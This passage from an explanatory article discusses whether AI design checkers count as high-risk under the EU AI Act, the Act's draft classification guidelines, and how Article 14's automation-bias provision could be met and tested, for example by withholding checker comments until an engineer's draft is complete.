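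Software that counts as a product in its own right under the EU's machinery rules is one exception, and would be high-risk if it needed a third-party assessment. Another is the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in critical infrastructure. A checker connected to the controls of a gas network would need a closer look than one that comments on a design document.

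The answer isn't final, because the guidelines were still a draft in May 2026 and quote the definition of a safety component from before the July amendment. The European Commission also acknowledges in *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The high-risk rules don't apply yet either. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

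Where Article 14 does apply, its provision on automation bias calls for awareness of the bias, but Skitka's training experiment suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Siddique's case for workflow qualification rests on a similar point, since the company using a checker decides who writes first and how long they have.

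Compliance would also be hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for deciding when overseers recognise automation bias. An inspector can confirm that engineers attended a course on automation bias, but not that they noticed the bias while reading a comment about a bypass pipe.

Article 14 allows oversight measures stronger than awareness, which providers can build into the system or specify for the user's organisation to put in place. A provider could, for example, build a checker that shows no comments until the engineer has saved a complete draft, and an inspector could verify this in a few minutes. A minimum time for writing that draft would be up to the engineer's employer.
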